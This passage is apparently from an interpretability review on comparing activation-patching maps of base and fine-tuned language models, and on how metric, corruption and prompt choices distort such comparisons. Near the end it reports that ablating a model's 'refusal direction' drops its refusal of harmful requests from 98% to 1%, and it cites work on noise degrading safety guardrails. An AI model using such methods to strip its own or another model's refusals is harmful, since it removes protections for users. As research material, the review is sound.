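$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,LD_{pt}}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,LD_*}}$$

and this can rise or fall as $b$ grows.

Suppose, as before, that the base model's logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Patching a middle layer brings it to 1, patching either adjacent layer brings it to −2, and patching either layer two away brings it to −3. The table shows the effects for the base model ($b = 1$), a less confident version ($b = 0.5$) and a more confident one ($b = 2$).

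| | Logit difference, base | Probability, b = 0.5 | Probability, b = 1 | Probability, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 5 | 0.503 | 0.713 | 0.880 |
| Each neighbour | 2 | 0.150 | 0.101 | 0.018 |
| Each outer layer | 1 | 0.063 | 0.029 | 0.002 |
| Middle layer's share of the sum | 45% | 54% | 73% | 96% |

Doubling the logits raises the effect of the middle layer from 0.713 to 0.880 and cuts that of its neighbours from 0.101 to 0.018. With a threshold of 0.05, the researcher would find three important layers in the base model and one in the more confident version. Nothing inside the model has changed, but the researcher could easily conclude that fine-tuning had concentrated the computation in a single layer.

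Dividing by the total effect doesn't solve the problem, because the total effect in probability is nearly the same in both models (0.964 at $b = 1$ and 0.999 at $b = 2$). After division, the middle layer restores 74% of the total effect at $b = 1$ and 88% at $b = 2$, while each neighbouring layer restores 10% and 2%, respectively.

The extreme values of $b$ explain the pattern. When $b$ is very small, softmax is nearly linear over the relevant range, so the effect in probability is roughly proportional to the effect in logit difference. When $b$ is very large, the probability of "Paris" is close to 1 whenever "Paris" leads and close to 0 whenever it trails, so the map only shows which patches change the top answer. A real probability map falls somewhere between these extremes, depending on the model's confidence. Maps of a base model and its overconfident fine-tuned version therefore don't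 quite measure the same quantity, even though they use the same formula.

A more confident model can also look less localised. If patching one layer brings the logit difference to 1 and patching another brings it to 3, the second effect is 31% larger than the first at $b = 1$ but only 13% larger at $b = 2$, because both patches now restore nearly all of the right answer's probability. This is most likely in studies that restore wide windows of layers, since their patches often make the right answer more probable than the alternative. Higher confidence also further limits the measured effect of harmful components, because the probability of "Paris" in the corrupted run is only 0.0003 at $b = 2$ and can't fall below zero.

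Fine-tuning can also shift a model's output towards one answer by a constant amount. If it adds 3 to the logit difference in every run, the corrupted run starts at −1 instead of −4. A patch that used to reach −2 now reaches 1, and its effect in probability rises from 0.101 to 0.462. Another patch that used to reach 1 now reaches 4, and its effect stays at 0.713. The ratio between the two effects falls from 7 to 1.5, so the computation seems to have spread out. An added constant cancels in normalised logit difference, just as a common factor does, so the metric is the same for any model whose logit difference is $b \cdot LD + c$.

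Real fine-tuning will rarely, if ever, fit this formula exactly, because it also changes individual logits in ways that depend on the prompt. The derivation proves that a change in confidence alone can produce a difference between two probability maps, but it does not show how much of any published difference is due to such a change.

### A new token takes the probability

Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model to begin its answers with a format token, such as a line break or the opening marker of a tool call. Fine-tuning sets the format token's logit to 6 in every run and changes nothing else. The logits of "Paris" and "Rome" are still 4 and 0 in the clean run, and 0 and 4 in the corrupted run.

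In the base model, the total effect in probability is still 0.96. In the fine-tuned model, the format token has most of the probability, and "Paris" has 0.119 in the clean run and 0.002 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.12. On a common colour scale, the fine-tuned model's whole map would be about an eighth as bright as the base model's, and it would look as if the model had lost the fact. But the total effect in logit difference is 8 in both models.

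Dividing by the total effect would give the wrong answer in this case too. A patch that moves both logits 63% of the way back, to 2.5 for "Paris" and 1.5 for "Rome", restores 74% of the lost probability of "Paris" in the base model and 23% in the fine-tuned one. Because the format token is so far ahead in the fine-tuned model, the probability of "Paris" is almost proportional to $e^{z_r}$, so most of the gain comes as the logit gets close to its clean value. The fine-tuned model's probability map would be fainter than the base model's before division and sharper after it.

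A researcher can avoid this by computing the probabilities over "Paris" and "Rome" alone, which removes the format token from the sum. The probabilities then depend only on the difference between the two logits, so they are the same in both models here. But they still change with $b$, so the problem in the previous example remains.

### Other metrics under the same two changes

The table shows how both changes affect the other common metrics. Each cell gives the total effect, followed by the share that the 63% patch restores. Probability difference is the probability of the right answer minus that of the contrast token.

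| Metric | Base model | All logits doubled | Format token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 8 (63%) | 16 (63%) | 8 (63%) |
| Probability | 0.96 (74%) | 1.00 (88%) | 0.12 (23%) |
| Probability difference | 1.93 (74%) | 2.00 (88%) | 0.23 (58%) |
| Log probability | 4.00 (93%) | 8.00 (98%) | 4.00 (65%) |
| KL divergence | 3.86 (94%) | 7.99 (98%) | 0.47 (81%) |
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 0 (undefined) |

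The change of scale distorts log probability less than it distorts probability. Log probability has no lower bound, so small effects remain visible. A patch that reaches −2 in the base model restores 47% of the answer there and 50% when all logits double. But once "Paris" is well ahead, its log probability is close to 0 and can hardly rise further, which is why the patch in the first two columns restores more than 90%. The format token keeps "Paris" far from certainty, so the log probability follows the logit of "Paris" almost exactly and the share drops to 65%. The total effect is 4.00 in both the base model and the model with the format token, so a researcher who checked only the totals would miss the change.

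KL divergence behaves much like log probability when the logits double, but with the format token, the total effect falls by nearly 90%. KL divergence weights each token by its probability in the clean run, and most of that weight is now on a token whose logit the corruption doesn't change.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of methods for finding important components, describes another weakness of KL divergence. The metric treats every shift of probability alike, so it can't distinguish a component that pushes the model towards the right answer from one that pushes it away from the wrong ones. It can also miss components that contribute negatively but matter to the behaviour. But it needs no contrast token, so it can be used when a question has several acceptable answers.

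Top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit, can't change when all logits grow by the same factor. But it is coarse, since a patch that raises the logit difference from −0.1 to 0.1 counts in full while one that raises it from −4 to −0.1 doesn't count at all. The constant preference described above would therefore change it a lot. If the format token has the highest logit in every run, accuracy is 0 in every run, so there is no lost accuracy for a patch to restore.

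Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, avoid interference from format tokens by checking only whether the right option has the highest logit of the four options in a multiple-choice question. This test is coarse, which is presumably one reason they also report a continuous measure.

### Where logit difference misleads

Normalised logit difference is the only metric in the table that stays the same in all three columns. This is a problem when fine-tuning changes how strongly the model computes an answer. Suppose that training on geography doubles the contribution of every component that supports "Paris". The total effect doubles, but each component's share of it stays the same, so the normalised map is identical to the base model's. The raw logit difference doubles, but it would also double if the model had become more confident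 about everything. Reporting the total effect next to the map at least shows that something has changed, and comparing the fine-tuned model with a rescaled copy of the base model can help distinguish the two explanations.

Before comparing two maps, Du and colleagues divide each map's range into 20 equal bins, set values in the lower ten to 0 and score the upper ten from 0.1 to 1. Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same factor therefore can't affect the result, so similar confidence doesn't explain why their maps are nearly identical. But the comparison also couldn't detect whether post-training had doubled every component's contribution.

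Uneven strengthening is more misleading. Suppose component A contributes 2 to the logit difference and component B contributes 6, so A accounts for 25% of the total. If fine-tuning doubles B's contribution without changing A's, A's share falls to 14%. The normalised map would show A losing importance, although only B has changed. The raw effects would show that A stayed at 2 while B rose from 6 to 12, provided the overall logit scale is the same in both models.

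#### Small denominators

Normalising also becomes unreliable when the corruption barely changes the logit difference. If the corruption lowers the difference from 4 to −4 in the base model but only from 1 to 0.5 in the fine-tuned one, a patch that adds 0.5 restores 6% of the lost difference in the base model and 100% in the fine-tuned model. A random fluctuation of 0.25 would be invisible in the base model's map but would look like the effect of a major component in the fine-tuned model's map.

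Zhang and colleagues had this problem with Pythia-160M, a small open model, on tasks that require it to complete a range of years or prices with a larger number. They ranked the attention heads by importance, patched more and more of them in that order, and expressed the result as a fraction of the full effect. The fraction should fall from 1 to 0, but on these tasks it went above 1.5 and below −0.5 for every ranking method, and even for random orderings. They attribute this to the small gap between the two runs that form the denominator. They are probably right, because the same procedure gave stable curves on the year task in GPT-2 small, where the gap was larger.

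A researcher can leave out prompts whose total effect is below a set minimum. The two models may fall below it on different prompts, so the researcher should use the same set of prompts for both and report how many remain. Averaging the patching effects and the total effects separately, then dividing the first average by the second, also keeps a few prompts with tiny total effects from dominating the result.

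#### A contrast token that is no longer the rival

Logit difference depends on the choice of contrast token. In the base model, "Rome" may be the main competitor of "Paris". A fine-tuned model may have learned to name the country instead, so that "France" has a logit of 5 in every run. A patch that restores "Paris" to 4 and "Rome" to 0 then scores 100% on logit difference, but the model still answers "France". The metric can also miss an effect. If fine-tuning adds a head that lowers the logit of "France", patching that head may greatly affect the model's answer without changing the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

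Poonia and Jain use a measure that doesn't depend on a single rival. They studied how a persona in the system prompt, such as "good student" or "bad student", affects a model's answers to MMLU questions. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They chose questions that the model answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under the other, so the two prompts differ only in the token for the persona. They then scored each patch by how much it raised the logit of the correct option relative to the mean logit of all four:

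$$\Delta_r = \bigl[\,l_{pt} - l_*\,\bigr] - \bigl[\,\bar{l}_{pt} - \bar{l}_*\,\bigr]$$

where $l$ is the logit of the correct option and $\bar{l}$ is the mean over the four options. This equals three quarters of the average change in logit difference between the correct option and each of the other three. Patching the early MLP layers and the middle attention layers gave consistently high scores across all ten pairs of personas.

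The measure suits a comparison of two models whose most likely wrong answers differ. However, it gives a very unlikely answer as much weight as a close competitor, and it works only if the researcher can list the plausible answers in advance. Like any raw logit difference, it also grows with $b$. This matters much less for Poonia and Jain, who compared personas within a model, but a researcher comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version would need to divide by the total effect first. A simpler precaution is to list the top few tokens in the clean, corrupted and patched runs of both models and check that $r'$ is still among them.

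#### A scale that differs between runs

The common factor cancels only if it is the same in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, and the final normalisation layer can change it from one run to the next. Suppose the model's last vector has length 10 and gives a logit difference of 4. A patch then adds a component of length 7.5 at right angles to everything the logits depend on. This increases the vector's length to 12.5, and the normalisation layer scales it back down, which reduces the logit difference to 3.2. The patch has an effect of −0.8 even though it added no information about Paris or Rome. Entropy neurons change a model's confidence in this way, so patching a layer that contains them, or one that drives them, can change the logit difference without adding information about the answer.

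Fine-tuning can make two models look different if it changes confidence more on some prompts than on others. Suppose a fine-tuned model is twice as confident as the base model on ordinary prompts and equally confident on corrupted ones. Its logit difference is 8 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and, if patching doesn't restore the extra confidence, 1 in the patched run. Patching then restores 5 out of 12, or 42%, compared with 63% in the base model. Such a model is plausible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's changes how confident a model is in it, so there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to scale confidence by the same factor on every prompt.

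To detect this, the researcher can record the length of the last vector before normalisation in all three runs. If the lengths are similar, the scale from this layer is about the same in each run. If they differ a lot, the researcher can repeat the measurement with the normalisation factor held at its clean value, which separates the effect on the answer from the effect on the scale.

### The case for probability difference

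Zhang and colleagues defend the probability difference, $P(r) - P(r')$, although most of the argument so far counts against it. They report it for tasks on which they think raw logits could mislead, such as those where other tokens may absorb a disproportionate amount of the probability, or where prompts may differ greatly in total log probability. They consider it easier to compare across prompts than the unnormalised logit difference because it always lies between −1 and 1.

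The two examples don't support the metric. They would be good reasons to distrust the logit of a single token, which means little on its own, but neither affects the difference between two logits. When another token absorbs the probability, as in the format-token example, the total effect measured by probability difference drops from 1.93 to 0.23.

The fixed range is a better argument for probability difference, but mainly when effects are averaged. A prompt on which the logit difference changes by 20 counts as much in an average as ten prompts on which it changes by 2, whereas no effect in probability difference can exceed 2. However, effects are compressed near both ends of the range, which also caused the trouble with probability. When $r$ and $r'$ together have all the probability, the probability difference is $2P(r) - 1$, so every effect is twice the effect in probability and depends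 on $b$ in the same way. A fixed range also doesn't keep ratios stable. Zhang and colleagues' rule is to use probability difference for the tasks with years and prices, and their fractions in Pythia-160M fell outside the range from 0 to 1 on these tasks.

Probability difference has two advantages. It is more robust than the probability of the right answer alone, because it also counts the fall in the contrast token's probability. With the format token, the share that the patch restores drops from 74% to 58% under probability difference, but from 74% to 23% under probability alone. Probability difference also extends to tasks with many right answers, which no single pair of tokens would represent well. To score the continuation of "from the year 1760 to the year 17", Zhang and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the endings above 60 and subtract those of all the others. They do something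 similar with a pool of about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs.

For a comparison of two models on such a task, the logarithm of the ratio between the two sums is a reasonable compromise. The effect of a format token outside both sets cancels, as it does in an ordinary logit difference. A common factor on the logits doesn't cancel exactly, because the sum of several exponentials doesn't simply scale with $b$, but no floor at 0 or ceiling at 1 flattens the result. Probability difference instead measures how much a patch changes what the model is likely to output. If the fine-tuned model almost never gives either answer, a small effect is correct by that measure, but it isn't evidence about where the model stores the fact.

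## Can the same corruption affect the base and the fine-tuned model differently?

The same corruption can affect the two models differently, and their patching effects can then differ even when patching brings both models to the same output. This follows from simple arithmetic, but it is much less clear how often fine-tuning causes such a difference, because there is little direct evidence.

### A gap between the corrupted runs

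Let $m$ be any metric, and write $b$ for the base model and $f$ for the fine-tuned one. The difference between their patching effects, $E_f$ and $E_b$, is

$$E_f - E_b = (m_{f,pt} - m_{b,pt}) - (m_{f,*} - m_{b,*})$$

Only the first bracket depends on which activation the researcher patches. The second bracket contains any gap between the corrupted runs, so that gap shifts every cell of the map by the same amount.

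Suppose the corruption leaves "Paris" with a probability of 0.13 in the base model and 0.03 in the fine-tuned model. Zhang and Nanda measured these values in a single model, under noise and under replacement. The values are therefore realistic for a corrupted run, but they don't show that two models differ by this much. The table gives the effects of three patches.

| What the patch does | Patched run, base | Patched run, fine-tuned | Effect, base | Effect, fine-tuned |
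|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores much of the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Changes nothing | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes what is left of the answer | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.03 |

In the top and bottom rows, the patched runs are the same in both models, but the effect is 0.10 higher in the fine-tuned one. In the top row, this looks like a helpful component has become stronger. In the bottom row, it looks like a harmful component has become weaker, though the lowest score a harmful component can get is −0.13 in the base model and −0.03 in the fine-tuned one. In the middle row, the patched runs differ by as much as the corrupted runs, so the two differences cancel. The gap between the corrupted runs therefore affects the comparison only at places where patching changes the result, which makes it easy to mistake for a property of those places.

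Dividing by the total effect makes the two models easier to compare when a patch is strong, but not when it is weak. Suppose the clean probability is 0.60 in both models, and corruption lowers it to 0.13 in the base model and 0.03 in the fine-tuned one. A patch that raises it to 0.50 restores 79% of the lost probability in the base model and 82% in the fine-tuned one, but a patch that raises it to only 0.20 restores 15% and 30%. Switching to logit difference doesn't remove the gap between the models. If the corrupted runs have logit differences of −2 and −4 and a patch brings both to 1, the effects are 3 and 5.

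The two corrupted runs can differ for at least two reasons. The corruption may remove more information from one model than from the other, or it may remove the same information from both, but the models make different predictions without it. A base model that can't identify the landmark in the prompt may still favour "Paris" because many landmarks are there, while a fine-tuned model may have learned to output "I don't know". Either difference could be worth reporting, but it concerns the model as a whole and isn't evidence about a particular layer.

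### When "three standard deviations" is the same noise

The size of the noise depends on the token embeddings, so if fine-tuning changed the embeddings, noise of three standard deviations may be a different perturbation in each model.

Many researchers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used LoRA to train three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful advice. They added the new matrices only to the attention and MLP modules, so the embeddings were the same before and after training. They didn't use noise, but if they had, noise set to three standard deviations of the embeddings would have been the same size in all of their models.

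Full fine-tuning can change the embeddings too. The researcher must then choose whether to use the same noise in both models or scale it to each model's own embeddings. The choice matters because the first layer rescales its input to a standard size, so the effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the embedding. If the embeddings have $d$ entries centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a typical embedding has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and the noise has length about $3\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The two are nearly at right angles, so their sum has length about $\sqrt{10}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Rescaling this sum shrinks the original embedding to about 32% of its usual length.

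If fine-tuning has lengthened the subject's embedding by 20% and the noise stays the same, 37% is left. This is equivalent to reducing the noise to 2.5 standard deviations, which may be too weak. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise corruption is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can recover the right answer.

Scaling the noise to each model solves this problem if all embeddings have grown by the same factor. But if fine-tuning changed mainly the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the standard deviation across all embeddings hardly changes and the problem remains. The researcher can check this by comparing the embeddings of the traced tokens in the two models.

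Tokens added during fine-tuning, such as role markers for a chat format, can also change the standard deviation. The effect is usually small if the researcher computes the standard deviation over the whole vocabulary. Adding 100 tokens to a vocabulary of 32,000 raises the standard deviation by only about 4%, even if that of the new embeddings is five times that of the old ones. But Zhang and Nanda compute it from the tokens in their set of prompts, where a chat template could make the added tokens a large share of the total. Computing it over the same ordinary tokens in both models is safer.

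A researcher could instead adjust the noise until both corrupted runs have the same score. This sets the second bracket in the formula to zero, but the two models then receive different inputs. If the fine-tuned model depends more on the subject's name, the adjustment also hides that. Equal noise is the better default, and the adjusted version is useful for checking whether the difference between the maps comes from the corrupted runs.

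### Sharing the noise draws

Each draw of the noise pushes the subject's embedding in a different direction, and some directions damage the answer more than others. Both models should therefore receive the same draws. The variance of the difference between their effects is

$$\text{Var}(E_f - E_b) = \text{Var}(E_f) + \text{Var}(E_b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(E_f, E_b)$$

The last term is zero with separate draws, and positive with shared draws if a draw that produces a larger effect in one model also tends to do so in the other. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 across draws in each model and the researcher averages over 10 draws. The standard error of the difference is 0.045 with separate draws, but 0.014 with shared draws if the effects have a correlation of 0.9. A difference of 0.05 between the models would therefore be unremarkable with separate draws but fairly convincing with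 shared ones.

Setting the same random seed doesn't always give both models the same noise. If one prompt has extra template tokens or the batches have different sizes, the subject's tokens can receive different random numbers. Saving and reusing the noise vectors avoids this. If the two models need different noise scales, the researcher can save draws with a standard deviation of 1 and multiply them by each model's scale. The corrupted run and all the patched runs should also use the same draw, because otherwise part of the measured patching effect comes from the change in noise.

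Using the same noise draws for both models only reduces random error. If the fine-tuned model is more sensitive to noise in general, the difference between the models will remain even after 1,000 draws.

### Noise outside both models' training

The same noise added to the same embeddings can affect the two models differently, because their later layers have different weights. Training shapes how a model responds to the inputs it sees, and ordinary training never includes embeddings with large random vectors added to them. Two models that agree on every normal sentence can therefore still fail in different ways on a noised one. Noise seems to disrupt the attention heads of a single model, and it may disrupt those of a second model differently.

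This argument is based on reasoning, not measurement. A search found no studies that compare how much the same embedding noise damages a base model and its fine-tuned version. The available evidence is about other kinds of noise.

The closest measurement is in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani and Scheutz, 2025), which found that more fine-tuning of Gemma 2B on maths problems didn't make it more resilient to noise in its activations. For pretraining, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that the longer a model has trained, the more a fixed amount of Gaussian noise in its weights harms its predictions. This shows that further training can change how sensitive a model is to a perturbation of constant size, although the noise was in the weights rather than the embeddings.

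The most reassuring evidence is that 18 language models, including Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and their chat versions, responded very similarly to noise in their input text. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) dropped words or changed characters in the inputs and measured how far this moved each model's next-token probabilities. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. Differences between models explained only 0.7% of the variation in response to dropped words and 4.6% for changed characters.

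Tao and colleagues attribute most of the difference between these two figures to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Changing one character can make a tokenizer split a word into several unrelated pieces, and tokenizers vary in how they do this. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally share a tokenizer, so they should differ even less.

However, a misspelt word still consists of real tokens, whose embeddings the model has seen in training, while a noised embedding generally corresponds to no token. Tao and colleagues also found that models with similar outputs under noise could have very different internal geometry. A patched run combines a clean activation with corrupted activations in the rest of the network, so the same patch may not work equally well in two corrupted runs, even if their outputs are the same.

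Tao and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change the response to noise. They continued training several models on noisy text, updating only the top layers. With 10% of characters changed, the average divergence fell from 0.30 to 0.17. The embeddings and lower layers hadn't changed, so the corruption entered the network in the same way before and after this training. The spread between the models' responses rose from 4.9% to about 12%, so no single correction would have worked for all of them.

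Some developers even add noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning. *NEFTune* (2023) describes a method of instruction tuning that adds random numbers to every token's embedding at each training step. The numbers are uniform between −1 and 1, multiplied by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the length of an embedding and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This differs from the noise in causal tracing, which is normally distributed and affects only the key tokens. But a model tuned this way has practised working with noised embeddings and its base model hasn't, so the tuned model may well keep more of the answer in the corrupted run. Its patching effects would then be smaller, even if it retrieves the fact in the same way.

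The last two examples involve deliberate training on noise. They show that fine-tuning can change a model's sensitivity, but not that ordinary instruction tuning changes it enough to matter.

### Replacement needs two answers from each model

With token replacement, the researcher can check that both models process the corrupted prompt as intended. Both should answer "Paris" to the Eiffel Tower prompt and "Rome" to the Colosseum prompt. If the fine-tuned model can no longer recall where the Colosseum is, its corrupted run may have a logit difference of −0.5 instead of −4, and the two traces no longer start from comparable values.

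This requirement can rule out many prompts. In Zhang and Nanda's set of paired facts, GPT-2 XL answered only 49.0% of the prompts correctly. If two models each answer 80% of prompts correctly and their errors are independent, both models will answer both prompts correctly in only 41% of pairs. Related models tend to make the same errors, so the real figure should be higher.

If researchers filter the prompts separately for each model, keeping only those it answers correctly, the two maps describe different sets of prompts. Suppose both models retrieve well-known facts at layer 10 and obscure ones at layer 20. The base model answers 80 well-known and 20 obscure prompts correctly, and the fine-tuned model answers 80 of each. Layer 10 will then account for 80% of the prompts in the base model's map but 50% in the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning would seem to have moved retrieval to a later layer,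 although the two models process every shared prompt identically. The same problem arises in some research on tool calls, which uses separate prompt pairs for each model.

Prakash and colleagues report box-tracking scores of 66% for Llama-7B and 82% for the versions tuned on arithmetic. If we kept only the prompts each model answers correctly, their 500 tasks would give about 330 prompts for the base model and 410 for a tuned one, so at least 80 of the tuned model's prompts would be missing from the base model's set.

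The solution is to keep only the pairs that both models answer correctly, but this removes the prompts on which fine-tuning made the most difference. A trace of the fine-tuned model alone can still show how it solves those prompts, and cross-model patching can compare the two models on them without a corrupted prompt. A parallel trace, however, can't show where the base model retrieves an answer that it doesn't give.

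Du and colleagues used the same pairs for every model in a family and selected them by their pattern of tokens, not by the models' answers. This kept about a third to a half of each original dataset and meant that all of the maps were based on the same statements, but it also let through statements that a model couldn't classify. For example, the fine-tuned Mistral model labelled false statements "TRUE" in a dataset with only 15 pairs left after selection, so its corrupted runs were already wrong. A comparison therefore needs to check each model's answers as well as use the same prompts.

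### Plain prompts and chat templates

A sentence can be ordinary input for one model and unusual for the other. "The Eiffel Tower is in" resembles the documents a base model was trained to continue. A chat-tuned model was later trained on conversations inside a template, so the bare fragment may be unusual input for it. If so, replacement still gives two similar sentences, but it loses part of its advantage over noise, and only in the chat-tuned model.

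Each of the three obvious ways to format the prompt has a drawback. If both models get plain text, the prompt may be unusual for the tuned model. If both get the chat template, the prompt is unusual for the base model, which may not have been trained on the role markers. If each model gets its usual format, the prompts differ, so a difference between the maps could come from the template.

Du and colleagues gave both models plain text, with four labelled examples before each statement, two true and two false. The examples make the task clear without a template, which is a sensible compromise when the answer is one word. This approach is less suitable for behaviour that mainly appears in conversations, such as refusing a request.

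Haseeb and Tahir largely avoid the problem because their "base" model had already been instruction-tuned, so conversations are familiar to all of their models. They gave the models identical prompts. Because they started from an instruction-tuned model, their comparison can show only what the last round of training changed, not what turned the original pretrained model into an assistant.

The best option is to trace the tuned model in both formats. If its two maps are nearly the same, the template can't explain much of the difference from the base model. If they differ as much as the base and tuned maps do, the researcher has no good reason to attribute the difference between the models to their weights.

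### Mean ablation and whose mean to use

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a dataset and measures how much this harms the answer. It needs no corrupted prompt, but a researcher comparing two models must choose between using each model's own average and using the same one for both.

Suppose that an attention head in the fine-tuned model adds $a$ to the logit difference on a particular prompt. Its average contribution is $\bar{a}_f$ in the fine-tuned model and $\bar{a}_b$ in the base model. If the later layers simply add this contribution to the output, replacing it with the base model's average removes

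$$a - \bar{a}_b = (a - \bar{a}_f) + (\bar{a}_f - \bar{a}_b)$$

The first term is how much the head's output on this prompt exceeds its average in the fine-tuned model, and the second is how much fine-tuning changed that average. With $a = 3.5$, $\bar{a}_f = 3$ and $\bar{a}_b = 1$, replacing the head's output with the fine-tuned model's average lowers it by 0.5, while replacing it with the base model's average lowers it by 2.5, so the head seems five times as important in the second case.

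Using each model's own average is better for testing whether the same heads carry information about the prompt in both models. Using the base model's average for both mixes this with the effect of fine-tuning and is closer to cross-model patching. The averages should come from the same prompts in the same format, because filtering the prompts separately for each model or adding a chat template for only one can change them.

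Mean ablation can have opposite effects on a base model and its fine-tuned version. Prakash and colleagues identified 175 attention heads that track objects in Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, and mean-ablated all the other heads in both models. Accuracy fell slightly in Goat-7B, from 0.82 to 0.81, but rose in Llama-7B, from 0.66 to 0.77, which narrowed the gap between them from 16 percentage points to 5 or less. Prakash and colleagues speculate that Llama-7B has heads that work against the right answer, and that the ablation removed their influence. That is plausible, but the result also means that the same ablation isn't a neutral baseline for the two models.

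### When noise is the only option

Replacement is usually the better corruption for comparing two models, because the researcher can check each model's answers to both prompts. If both models know the second fact well, the probability of the original answer is close to zero in both corrupted runs, so it can differ only slightly between the models. However, a probability that low has little room to fall, which hides harmful components that would reduce it.

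Some prompts have no suitable replacement, for example because the subject has an unusual name that splits into seven tokens. When two models are compared, a good replacement may also be unusable because one of the models doesn't know the answer to it. Noise needs only one right answer from each model, while replacement needs two. If each model is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, 64% of prompts are usable with noise, compared with 41% of pairs with replacement. This is an advantage for noise if fine-tuning has made the model forget many facts, because the pairs still usable with replacement may then be unrepresentative.

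A comparison that has to use noise should apply the same saved draws to both models at several noise levels, and report each model's clean and corrupted scores alongside the maps. If the fine-tuned model's peak is lower at three standard deviations but not at four, the model probably tolerates noise better. If the two models' peaks are in different layers at every noise level that destroys the answer in both, a difference in noise tolerance is a much less likely explanation.

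## How far do published comparisons of base and fine-tuned models depend on these choices?

Published comparisons mostly find that fine-tuning does not move the main sites of a computation, and this finding depends fairly little on the corruption or the metric. Claims about how much fine-tuning changed are less robust, because they often depend on a cut-off that the researchers chose. Most of the studies use one corruption and one metric for each experiment, so we can only infer what a different choice would have shown.

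### Maps that hardly change

The best evidence of stability comes from Du and colleagues, who turned true statements into false ones by swapping the subject. The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version had a correlation between 0.98 and 0.998 on all seven datasets. The largest difference in any cell was between 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. In both models, the patches that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token.

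The corruption and the metric both suit the purpose. The false statement is an ordinary sentence for either model, and log(P("TRUE")/P("FALSE")) is a logit difference, so probability on other tokens cancels out. Noise would probably have worked less well, because it could hide which city the sentence names and leave the model to output a default label. In the failed Mistral trace, a default of "TRUE" badly distorted the map.

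The weakness is the 20-bin scaling that Du and colleagues apply to each map after patching and before comparison. It sets the lower half of the range to zero, so it removes weak effects as well as differences in overall size. If the logit difference ranges from −4 to 4 across a map, any patch that brings it to 0 or below counts as zero, even if it restored nearly half of the range. If a site restored 45% of the range in the base model and nothing after fine-tuning, both maps would show zero there.

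High correlations are also easier to get than they seem, because most cells are zero in both maps. For example, two maps with 32 layers and 15 positions might both score 1 in the same 40 cells. If the fine-tuned model's map also has five cells at 0.5, at a site the base model lacks, the correlation is still 0.98.

The largest cell differences are therefore more informative than the correlations. On statements that one number is smaller than another, the two scores for a cell at the subject or object differ by 0.5. If the scores are 0.4 and 0.9, the underlying results are about a quarter of the range apart. If they are 0 and 0.5, the results could be 20% to 75% of the range apart. The edge of a bright region probably moved by a layer or so, but the published numbers don't rule out a small new site.

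Du and colleagues also tested facts from the data used to fine-tune some of the models, because training might move only the facts it covers. The correlation between the base and instruct maps was 0.998, the highest of the seven. The statements varied in length, so they averaged the results over three groups of tokens: those that differ between the two statements, the last token, and all the others. Averaging tends to make maps more alike, so this correlation isn't quite comparable with the other six.

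#### Moving activations between the two models

Du and colleagues found that activations almost always transferred from the base model to the post-trained one, but often failed to transfer in the opposite direction. They infer that post-training adds new representations of knowledge. They present these results as heat maps without summary statistics, so it is hard to tell how often transfer failed.

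The asymmetry fits their conclusion, but it could have another cause. A patch copies everything the source model has computed at that position, and a post-trained model may have added information there unrelated to the fact. This extra information could make the base model fail even if both models represent the fact identically.

In a more selective experiment, they subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones to get a "truthfulness direction", then added or subtracted this direction to flip a model's answer. In the instruct model, the base model's direction worked about as well as the instruct model's own, and the scores differed by at most 0.04 on six datasets.

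The score here is a normalised probability difference, although the tracing experiment used log probabilities. In one example, the instruct model goes from "TRUE" at probability 1.00 to "FALSE" at probability 1.00 with either direction. One direction could have moved the logits twice as far as the other without changing the score, so the result shows that both directions are strong enough to flip the answer, but not that they are equally strong.

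Refusal appears to behave differently. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own "refusal direction" reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95%. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

Some of this contrast may come from the set-up. The researchers gave the instruct model its official chat template and the base model a simpler one of their own. They also chose the best token position for each model, the last token in the instruct model and the fourth from last in the base model. Directions taken from different positions could differ even within one model.

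Du and colleagues used the same layer and position for both versions of Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, which makes these comparisons cleaner. In Gemma, removing the base model's direction left refusals at 87%, compared with 0% when the tuned model's own direction was removed. In Qwen, removing the base model's direction reduced refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached with the tuned model's own. The Qwen result looks more like a partial success, though Du and colleagues count both as failed transfers. But adding the base model's direction to make Qwen refuse harmless requests worked less well, producing 27% refusals compared with 68% for the tuned model's own.

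#### A baseline from another study

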